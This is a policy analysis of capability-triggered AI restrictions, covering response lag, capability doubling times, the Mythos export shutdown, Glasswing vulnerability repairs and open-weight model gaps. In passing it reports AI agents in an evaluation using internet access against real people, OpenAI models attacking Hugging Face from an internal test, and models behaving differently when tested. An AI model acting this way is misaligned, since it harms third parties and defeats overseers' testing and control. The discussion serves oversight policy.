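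Kapoor and Narayanan think unilateral action appeals to governments because Congress has become so slow to pass ordinary laws. Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before the new Congress takes office in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If he fails, officials will still have the export letter to use in a later emergency.

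## Would a trigger fire in time if progress is fast?

In June 2026 a Commerce Department letter took two Anthropic models offline in under five hours. Most responses take far longer, because somebody first has to notice the danger and the safeguards may need months of engineering. If models improve quickly in the meantime, a trigger can fire too late even when its threshold looked sensible.

### The four parts of the lag

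Response lag has four parts. The first is detection, which ends when a person or body with the power to act learns that an indicator has crossed its threshold. The second is decision, which ends when that person or body chooses a response. The response then needs time to take legal effect, and the company needs time to implement it. The figures below are invented to show how preparation changes the total.

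| Part of the lag | Government starts from nothing | Government has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Decision | 9 months | 3 days |
| Legal effect | 3 months | None |
| Implementation | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Total | 18 months | About 1 month |

A trigger mainly shortens the decision, since lawmakers have already chosen the response. It does nothing by itself to speed up detection or implementation.

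Suppose that a measured ability doubles every *d* months and that the lag is *L* months. Before the safeguards work, the ability grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

If serious harm becomes likely at a level *D*, the threshold *T* therefore has to be no higher than

*T* = *D* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

With an 18-month lag and a three-month doubling time, the ability doubles six times and grows 64-fold. If the danger level on some test were 640 points, the threshold would have to be 10. With a nine-month doubling time, the ability would grow only fourfold, so the threshold could be 160. Cutting the lag to one month helps even more. With a three-month doubling time, the ability would then grow about 1.26-fold, so the threshold could be just over 500.

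A low threshold can trigger restrictions years too early if progress slows. A threshold set 64 times below the danger level gives 18 months of warning if the ability keeps doubling every three months. If the doubling time lengthened to 14 months just after the threshold was crossed, the restriction would begin seven years before the danger, five and a half years earlier than intended. Setting the threshold too high is worse for safety. A threshold four times below the danger level, chosen for a nine-month doubling time, gives only six months of warning if the ability starts doubling every three months.

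### How fast are models improving?

One of the fastest documented trends is in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in eight open-ended research tasks. The tested model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments on a single AI chip for up to 40 hours of computing. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

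The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. For an 18-month lag, that interval implies a safety margin between 12-fold and about 1,500-fold.

In November 2025, a careful regulator who relied on the 14-month doubling time and expected an 18-month lag would have set the threshold a factor of about 2.4 below the danger level. At the new, faster rate, models would have gone from the threshold to the danger level in less than four months, long before the 18-month lag was over.

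METR, the nonprofit that helped develop if-then commitments, publishes a better-known indicator called the time horizon. It is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model has about a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

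These rates imply very different margins:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 3.0 months | 1.26-fold | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| Time horizon (METR, January) | 4.3 months | 1.17-fold | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| Invented slower measure | 9 months | 1.08-fold | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |

AI may also be shortening the doubling times. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times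 the earlier pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

Doubling the pace halves *d*, which squares the safety margin a regulator needs. A regulator who needed a fourfold margin at the old pace would now need a 16-fold one. Across METR's whole range, that margin would be between about 4.6-fold and 56-fold.

### Forecasts that moved within months

The AI Futures Project treated METR's finding as urgent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

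An 18-month response that began in December 2026 would be ready in June 2028. On this forecast, that would probably be too late for the first of those systems and might be too late for the second. The main duties in the SAFE AI Act would start in September 2028 at the earliest, on the timetable above.

The forecasters' record is a reason to be careful with their dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, the group said its timelines had barely changed. By November, it thought AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under its most aggressive model, the probability of that much acceleration by November was below 4%.

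Changing a forecast after a surprise is sensible, but a law that tied its threshold to the group's expected dates would have looked too strict in February and too lax in November. The surprise is also evidence that progress can speed up faster than people who study it full-time expect. Cotra (2026) similarly reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

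### Why no score is the same as danger

Calculating the margin a trigger needs to cover the lag is simple, but it requires a measure that rises in step with danger, and nobody has one. Jaffe and Sherburn's results show how much the choice of measure matters. Besides the compute multiplier, they tracked how good each model's final result was, regardless of how much computing it used. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. An 18-month lag would require a margin of about 2.4-fold on that score, but 64-fold on the compute multiplier from the same tasks and models.

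Models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but their best results have improved more slowly. The first trend matters more if a company is short of computing power for its experiments. Neither trend helps much in judging a danger that depends on original ideas. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, it found none with a major component new to the research literature.

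An extra point on an AI benchmark can represent a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where an extra degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale. Scores can therefore rank models fairly well without showing how much better one is than another. A model that gives a novice correct advice on nine of the ten steps in making a virus may cause no harm, while a model that also gets the tenth right could cause a catastrophe.

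Some indicators can't keep doubling even if the danger does. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister, which the government published on 29 November. According to the letter, AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February. That share has since reached the 26% mentioned earlier, so it can double only once more without exceeding 100%. The letter's figure for OpenAI has no such limit. Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, compared with half a day at the start of the year. This 12-fold increase implies a doubling time of about three months, but it measures how much work the agents do, not how dangerous they are.

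Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate of the time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that ratio stayed constant and the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, real work would lag behind the benchmark by nearly two years, longer than the 18-month lag.

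Naam's comparison is a good reason not to turn benchmark scores directly into dates. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose the tasks that models do well and try repeatedly. Models' average performance on messy office work is therefore a poor guide to the best result a determined user can get.

### Why jumps break the formula

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but outsiders see it rise in steps as companies release new models. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 60 days after Opus 5. Releases this frequent are harmless if each raises ability only a little.

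Some jumps in capability between releases are large. Cotra reports that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, an increase of about 2.4 times. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true jump could have been negligible or very large.

If *J* is the largest jump that could occur between two measurements, a model just below the threshold could be followed by one that is *J* times better. The threshold then has to be no higher than

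*T* = *D* / (*J* × 2^(*L*/*d*))

With a one-month lag and a three-month doubling time, a possible 2.4-fold jump raises the margin from 1.26-fold to about threefold. Officials can't make the jump smaller by acting faster, but testing a model at several points during training would help, since it might split one large step into several smaller ones. Still, nobody can set a firm upper limit on *J*, because a new training method could produce a bigger jump than any before it. If a model goes from well below the threshold to well above the danger level in one step, even a one-month lag leaves a month without protection.

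### How quickly did Washington react to Mythos?

The American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models gives some real numbers for the lag. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, but kept it from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's concern to this.

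| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | – |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a classified hacking benchmark and a voluntary testing scheme | 56 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 10 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions | 18 |
| 1 August | The 60 days allowed for the benchmark end | 32 |
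| 4 August | Officials are due to show companies a draft of the testing scheme | 3 |

The first formal response took eight weeks, and the draft of a voluntary scheme took 119 days. Just before the August meeting, SiliconANGLE reported that the White House had not yet published how companies would submit their models or how anyone would test them. By 4 December, 241 days after the announcement, Congress had passed no law requiring such tests.

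This was quick by regulatory standards, but Anthropic moved faster. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing the preview and a week after the president's order. The government had no finished testing scheme, so it improvised with export controls three days later.

If hacking ability doubled every three months, it would have grown about 2.5-fold in those 119 days. Nobody has shown that it grew this fast, and the doubling time in Jaffe and Sherburn's work is for research, not hacking. Still, a threshold set only slightly below the danger level would have been too high for a process this slow.

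Once the Commerce Department had decided to use an existing power, its decision took legal effect and was implemented in an evening. Officials spent most of the four months deciding what they wanted and working out how to measure it. A law that settled the test and the response beforehand could have saved much of that time, if its drafters had thought to cover hacking.

### Warnings that arrive late or never

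Detection can fail even when a good indicator exists. Evaluators often get only brief access to a model, shortly before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. It looked for signs that AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold. A trigger that depends on a yes-or-no answer would need a test designed to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

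Testing models only at release also lengthens the lag. If a company develops a model for six months before anyone tests it for a dangerous ability, the lag includes those six months. At a three-month doubling time, they quadruple the necessary margin. A trigger tied to release also won't fire for a model the company never releases.

A trigger for automated AI research has to cover internal use, because a model can speed up research even if it is never released to customers. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to an existing example, an unreleased system that Anthropic's August report calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep it internal, such as its being specialised for the company's own work.

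Reports about internal models have their own delay. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged, as described above, that they might have crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own declaration came five days later. If the July models had crossed the threshold, detection alone took 118 days from 15 July, even though METR had much better access than most regulators would.

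The public version of the August report also sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic publicly said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the version it gave METR, the company added that it might plausibly have passed that point. A regulator who relied on the public version would not have seen that caveat.

Outside checks can finish after a company has already built a newer model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR posted the review on 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.7. The large biology trial described above also ended after Anthropic had built stronger models.

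Sometimes the test stops working. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Until longer tasks appeared on 20 November, six and a half months later, one of the most widely cited indicators of AI progress could not clearly separate the strongest models. METR also says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. When it last updated the page, it had no figures for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

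AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents in one evaluation used their internet access to act against real people. It reported the incident in August and could resume most evaluations only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The pause was clearly right, but a trigger that depended on those tests could not have fired for weeks. A second laboratory that could take over the testing would reduce this risk.

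A model may also behave differently during testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch unwanted behaviour are weakening.

One remedy is for the law to treat a model as having crossed the threshold, until a test shows otherwise, if its developer hasn't tested it within, say, three months. This would give developers a reason to arrange tests on time. The rule would be unfair if the government's laboratory caused the delay, so it would need an exception for a developer that had offered its model for testing.

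### What happened to bank capital triggers

American banking law has a longer record of automatic triggers. In 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open while their losses grew, Congress introduced a system called prompt corrective action. Its indicator is a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund have to. If capital falls below the required minimum, the bank must submit a plan to restore it and limit its growth. If tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, the regulator generally has to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

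The 2008 financial crisis tested these rules on a large scale. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). The insurance fund lost money on every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were similar to the losses on failed banks that had not gone through the process.

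The GAO found that the capital triggers limited regulators' ability to act promptly, because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before they reduce capital. Regulators had discretion to step in sooner but did not use it consistently. The GAO recommended that they consider additional triggers tied to unsafe banking practices.

Most regulators and others whom the GAO consulted thought that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But Congress had mainly addressed the delay in deciding how to respond, by telling regulators what to do once capital fell. Detection still depended on a late indicator.

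Reported AI incidents are the closest equivalent to bank capital, since both change after something has gone wrong. Capability evaluations can reveal a problem earlier, much as a bank examiner can spot reckless lending before the loans default. Banking also suggests that letting officials act early is less effective than requiring them to, because they often wait when they have the choice.

### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

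Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the formula measures the wrong interval. A dangerous ability causes harm only after people start using it, and they expect adoption to take years. If *A* is the number of months between the arrival of an ability and serious harm, society has that much extra time, and the necessary margin falls to

2^((*L* − *A*)/*d*)

With an 18-month lag and a three-month doubling time, a 12-month adoption delay reduces the margin from 64-fold to fourfold. If adoption takes 18 months or more, the threshold can be set at the level where the ability first appears.

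This is a strong reply for harms that require many organisations to change how they work. A law about job losses could probably wait for employment data, because employers won't all reorganise in the same quarter. Naam's figures also support this reply, since even AI companies get much less from models in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

The delay is much shorter when one capable user is enough. A criminal can use a new hacking ability on the day a model is released, and an AI company can use a new research ability even before release and has a strong incentive to do so. For these dangers *A* may be close to zero. If it is, a regulator who assumed 12 months would set the threshold 16 times too high at a three-month doubling time. The allowance for adoption should therefore differ between triggers.

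### When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

Another reply is that early evidence is poor and waiting improves it. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark and METR's study of Anthropic both appeared in the autumn of 2026, and governments learned things from them that nobody could have measured well a year before. A restriction adopted in 2025 would have had to rely on much weaker evidence.

Waiting has a value that can be calculated. Take the earlier example in which a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a needless restriction costs 1 and a missed danger costs 20. Restricting the model immediately has an expected cost of 0.9, because the restriction is needless nine times out of ten. Suppose a test can flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the regulator waits for the result and restricts only a flagged model, the expected cost falls to 0.29:

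- 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.20 for dangerous models that the test misses
- 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 for harmless models that it flags

Waiting therefore lowers the expected loss from 0.9 to 0.29, as long as no harm occurs before the result arrives. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous model causes the harm in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.29 + 1.8*h*, so waiting is better only if *h* is below about 34%. A two-week test would usually keep *h* well below that level. A year-long trial might not, especially if developers were deploying the model widely while it ran.

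Waiting for a test result also makes sense only if the result could change the decision. The result of the earlier test, which caught only 40% of dangerous models, could not, so waiting for it would only add risk. Waiting would also only add risk if the developer had already replaced the tested model with a much stronger one. Waiting is therefore most valuable when evidence improves faster than models do. In 2026 METR had difficulty keeping its tests hard enough, which suggests that for some abilities models were improving faster than the evidence.

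A regulator can sometimes get most of the benefit of waiting with less of the risk. A developer could limit a new model to a small group of vetted users until the test ended. That would lower *h* and cost less than a full restriction, but it would do little about dangers from the developer's internal use.

### Shortening the lag

Governments can control their own preparations more easily than they can control how fast models improve. Under the formula, at a three-month doubling time, each three months that preparation cuts from the lag halves the margin, so the threshold can be twice as high and will restrict fewer harmless models. People who dislike early restrictions therefore have a good reason to support a well-staffed regulator.

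Different preparations shorten different parts of the lag. Detection requires permanent staff, tests that are ready before the models are, and access to models during development. METR says the runs for a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks and people have to check the results for cheating. More staff and sturdier software could save some of those days. Existing legal authority removes the wait for a new statute, as the June shutdown showed. Rehearsals would help companies carry out an order without cutting off more users than necessary.

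Some safeguards will remain slow whatever the government does. Switching off a hosted model takes minutes, but protecting its parameters against the most capable state attackers could take years, if anyone can do it at all. If that security takes two years to build and capability doubles every three months, its trigger would have to fire at 1/256 of the danger level, when almost nobody would accept a severe restriction.

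Two thresholds would make this more practical. When a model crossed the lower one, its developer would have to start building the slow safeguard but could continue its other work. When the model crossed the higher one, just below the danger level, the developer would have to stop extending the model's abilities or use until the safeguard was ready. A false alarm at the lower threshold would waste some money on security, though that security would have other uses. The more costly step of stopping would require stronger evidence. Because a company can stop a training run or limit access quickly, the higher threshold would need only a small margin plus an allowance for jumps in ability.

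## What would a triggered restriction achieve if rivals are months behind?

A restriction can start on time and still fail if attackers switch to another model. Suppose a triggered restriction keeps criminals from using a closed model, which is available only through its developer, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears four months later. The restriction has delayed the criminals by four months. That delay is valuable only if defenders use it. Some dangers also don't come from criminals.

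### Why restriction alone is brittle

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Countries slowed the spread of those weapons with a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They could enforce the limits to some extent because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the same approach would not work for AI:

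1. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months.
2. A limit on what leading companies may release therefore holds back a dangerous ability for months, not years.
3. To hold it back longer, a government would have to extend the limit to open-weight models and then to online access to capable closed ones, with licences deciding what anyone may release. The restriction has to keep expanding or it fails.
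4. The work would never end, because other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI.
5. A country that relies on this single barrier leaves its other defences weak. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could break the barrier, and the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared.

The measures in the third step would have two of the essay's three features of an extraordinary intervention, because they would be precautionary and would burden people who aren't responsible for the harm.

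The comparison with uranium works better for training a model than for copying one. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre full of advanced chips, which governments can find and partly control. But a published model costs almost nothing to copy, while every new bomb needs more uranium. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also strip out an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can withdraw the model.

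The fifth step is an argument only against restriction without resilience. Adding a restriction doesn't make society more fragile unless it persuades people to neglect other defenses. That does happen, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it is happening now, because ordering a few companies to comply takes far less effort than strengthening thousands of institutions.

They also come close to the hedgers' position by conceding that government review before release is a fairly mild measure, and that a good review could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. On this view, a temporary restriction can succeed if it lasts long enough for defenders to use the time.

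### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026) published the latest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

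For a restriction, the gap on the day the open model came out matters more, because attackers can switch to it from that day. Kimi was then only 64 days behind. If a trigger had blocked the public release of Fable 5.1, it would have delayed general access to that level of ability by about two months.

A general score is a poor measure of a particular danger, and the gap for hacking is longer. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and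 Barry, 2026) reported a similar gap in October for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* suggests, based on private tests, that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But AISI may have slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A planner could reasonably expect a restriction on hacking ability to provide between four months and a year of extra time, but would be unwise to count on more than six months.

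### What the limited release of Mythos bought

Anthropic tried something close to a triggered restriction in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). No law required this, but a trigger on hacking ability might well have produced the same arrangement.

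An open model came close to Mythos Preview within about five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.ai then published the model's parameters, apparently by early September. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 points on Epoch's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. By October the best closed models had reached 171, so companies with access to them still had an advantage over anyone using an open model.

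Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the part of Glasswing that concerns open-source software, which is the only part where outsiders can follow how well defenders used the time.

| Stage | Flaws as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
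| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside check.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives an even lower count. Its critical piece *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 4,866 were with maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's count of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only those with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repairs, but it is still only one in eight of the flaws reported.

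Repairs are also falling further behind. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Since then, Anthropic has reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers have patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

That overstates the danger, because many of the reports are wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of them. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. But the people who handle real reports also have to spend time on false ones. KIberblick, which runs its own much smaller search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, and attributes this to checking each one before reporting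 it.

Large companies probably did better. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, far more than the open-source count. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without announcing each fix. The head start therefore seems to have helped most where a company owned the software and employed people to repair it.

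Users also remain at risk after a patch is released, until they install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Because attackers can learn from the fixes, defenders need to install patches within days or hours.

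### What attackers did in the autumn

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted roughly this. The illegal resale also shows that people can get around a restriction on a closed model before any open model catches up.

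The rise began at about the time GLM-5.3's parameters were released, but the agency did not blame a particular model. Attackers may not have needed a very strong one, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These included forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces, which an AI agent can find in minutes. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency had seen.

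This weakens the case for how defenders used the extra months. Glasswing looked for unknown flaws in important software, while many of the autumn's victims had left known weaknesses open. Finding a subtle error in an operating system does little for an organisation that never changed an old password. VulnCheck's count is consistent with this mismatch, since attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. The low figure could also mean that the repairs came in time, and the data fit both explanations.

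Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers whether the delay mattered. Early in the autumn he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos's parameters in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level with little visible effect. By 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws and several large hacks, he still mostly believed this but was "nervous about it". But large companies had been repairing their products for five months when GLM-5.3 came out, so its mild effect doesn't show that the same model would have been harmless in April.

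Another period of this kind may already have begun. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model could do the same by the spring or summer of 2027. But AISI warns that past gaps don't reliably predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

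### Making the months useful

The value of a delay depends on how ready defenders are when it starts. Let *G* be the number of months before attackers get an equivalent model, *S* the months that defenders need to find money and staff, and *R* the months that the repairs then take. If defenders start when the trigger fires, attackers with the new ability will face unrepaired systems for

*S* + *R* − *G* months,

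or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose that *G* and *R* are both six months. A team that already has its money and staff finishes just as the open model arrives. A team that first needs five months to get them leaves systems exposed for five months. If nobody starts until the attacks begin, the exposure lasts 11 months, exactly as it would have without the restriction, which has only postponed the damage.

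Glasswing produced findings faster than people could review and fix them. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and several maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need time to design patches. A government that wants more repairs should therefore pay for reviewers and maintainers before it pays for more searching. Many maintainers are volunteers whose code runs inside profitable products, so the government could reasonably ask the companies that use the code to share the cost.

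Hospitals and small utilities need a different kind of help because they rarely write their own software, and a hospital may have to keep an old scanner running because it cannot afford a new one. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for them, and rewards for outsiders who report their weaknesses. Someone must then do the repairs. This could be a shared regional team that installs updates, closes unneeded connections and practises restoring records from backups. Backups are useful even when an attack succeeds, which distinguishes resilience from prevention. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic has begun to bring its models to defenders of industrial equipment through 11 security firms. But a small water company still needs the staff to act on what the models find.

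For biological weapons, the most useful safeguards lie outside software. Even with good advice from a model, an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and develop practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose tracking access to other dangerous materials and having trusted experts try to defeat these controls with AI's help, to find the gaps. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, so it would still offer protection after an open model caught up. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so the rules must cover every supplier. Writing the standard, installing the software and inspecting the companies would probably take longer than the delay a trigger can provide.

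These measures therefore need money before the trigger fires. A law could release some funds automatically at the threshold to pay for overtime and contractors, but that money couldn't produce trained engineers within a week or get thousands of hospitals to join a programme they had never heard of. Permanent teams would have to exist already, and the extra money would let them work faster.

The teams could be worth funding even if the trigger never fires. A finance minister might object that they would draw salaries for years, while an unused restriction would cost almost nothing. But criminals are already attacking hospitals, and the NCSC's findings suggest that basic repairs would help against models that exist today. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), makes a related economic argument that a country that adopts advanced AI later but loses less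 to accidents and misuse could end up with greater net benefits than one that adopted it first. That gives governments a reason to fund resilience even if they expect every restriction to fail.

### Should the restriction cover open models too?

A government could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open models as well. Review before release would be most valuable for open models because, unlike closed models, they can't be switched off after a mistake. The American government's voluntary testing scheme has so far left them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai's early access programme for security partners suggests that an open developer can give defenders a head start and still publish its model.

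A lasting ban would do much more harm than a delay. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. One critic of open release replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both points are sound, and together they favour a delay over a ban, and helping hospitals during it. But most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American or European rule would have little power over their developers.

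A restriction against misuse should therefore usually end once an equally capable open model is available. Keeping it longer would mainly inconvenience ordinary users, although safeguards that burden them little, such as filters on the most dangerous requests, may still stop some careless attackers. The next closed model could be restricted in the same way, so that defenders always have a better model than criminals can download. The public would get each new model some months late, which is a substantial drawback if the flaws found in the meantime aren't repaired.

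### Loss of control inside one company

The argument about rivals assumes that a person chooses a model to do harm. Jackson separately lists harm that AI systems cause by themselves, and a competitor's model is no substitute in those cases. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test. If a trigger had stopped that test, the attack would not have happened, and no competitor's model would have carried it out instead.

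Suppose that four companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system next year. The chance that at least one does is about 18.5%, and stopping one company's work lowers it to about 14.3%. If instead all four offered models that were equally useful to criminals, shutting down one company's model would not stop any criminal who could switch to another.

As with automated AI research, the restriction would have to cover training and internal use, not just public release.

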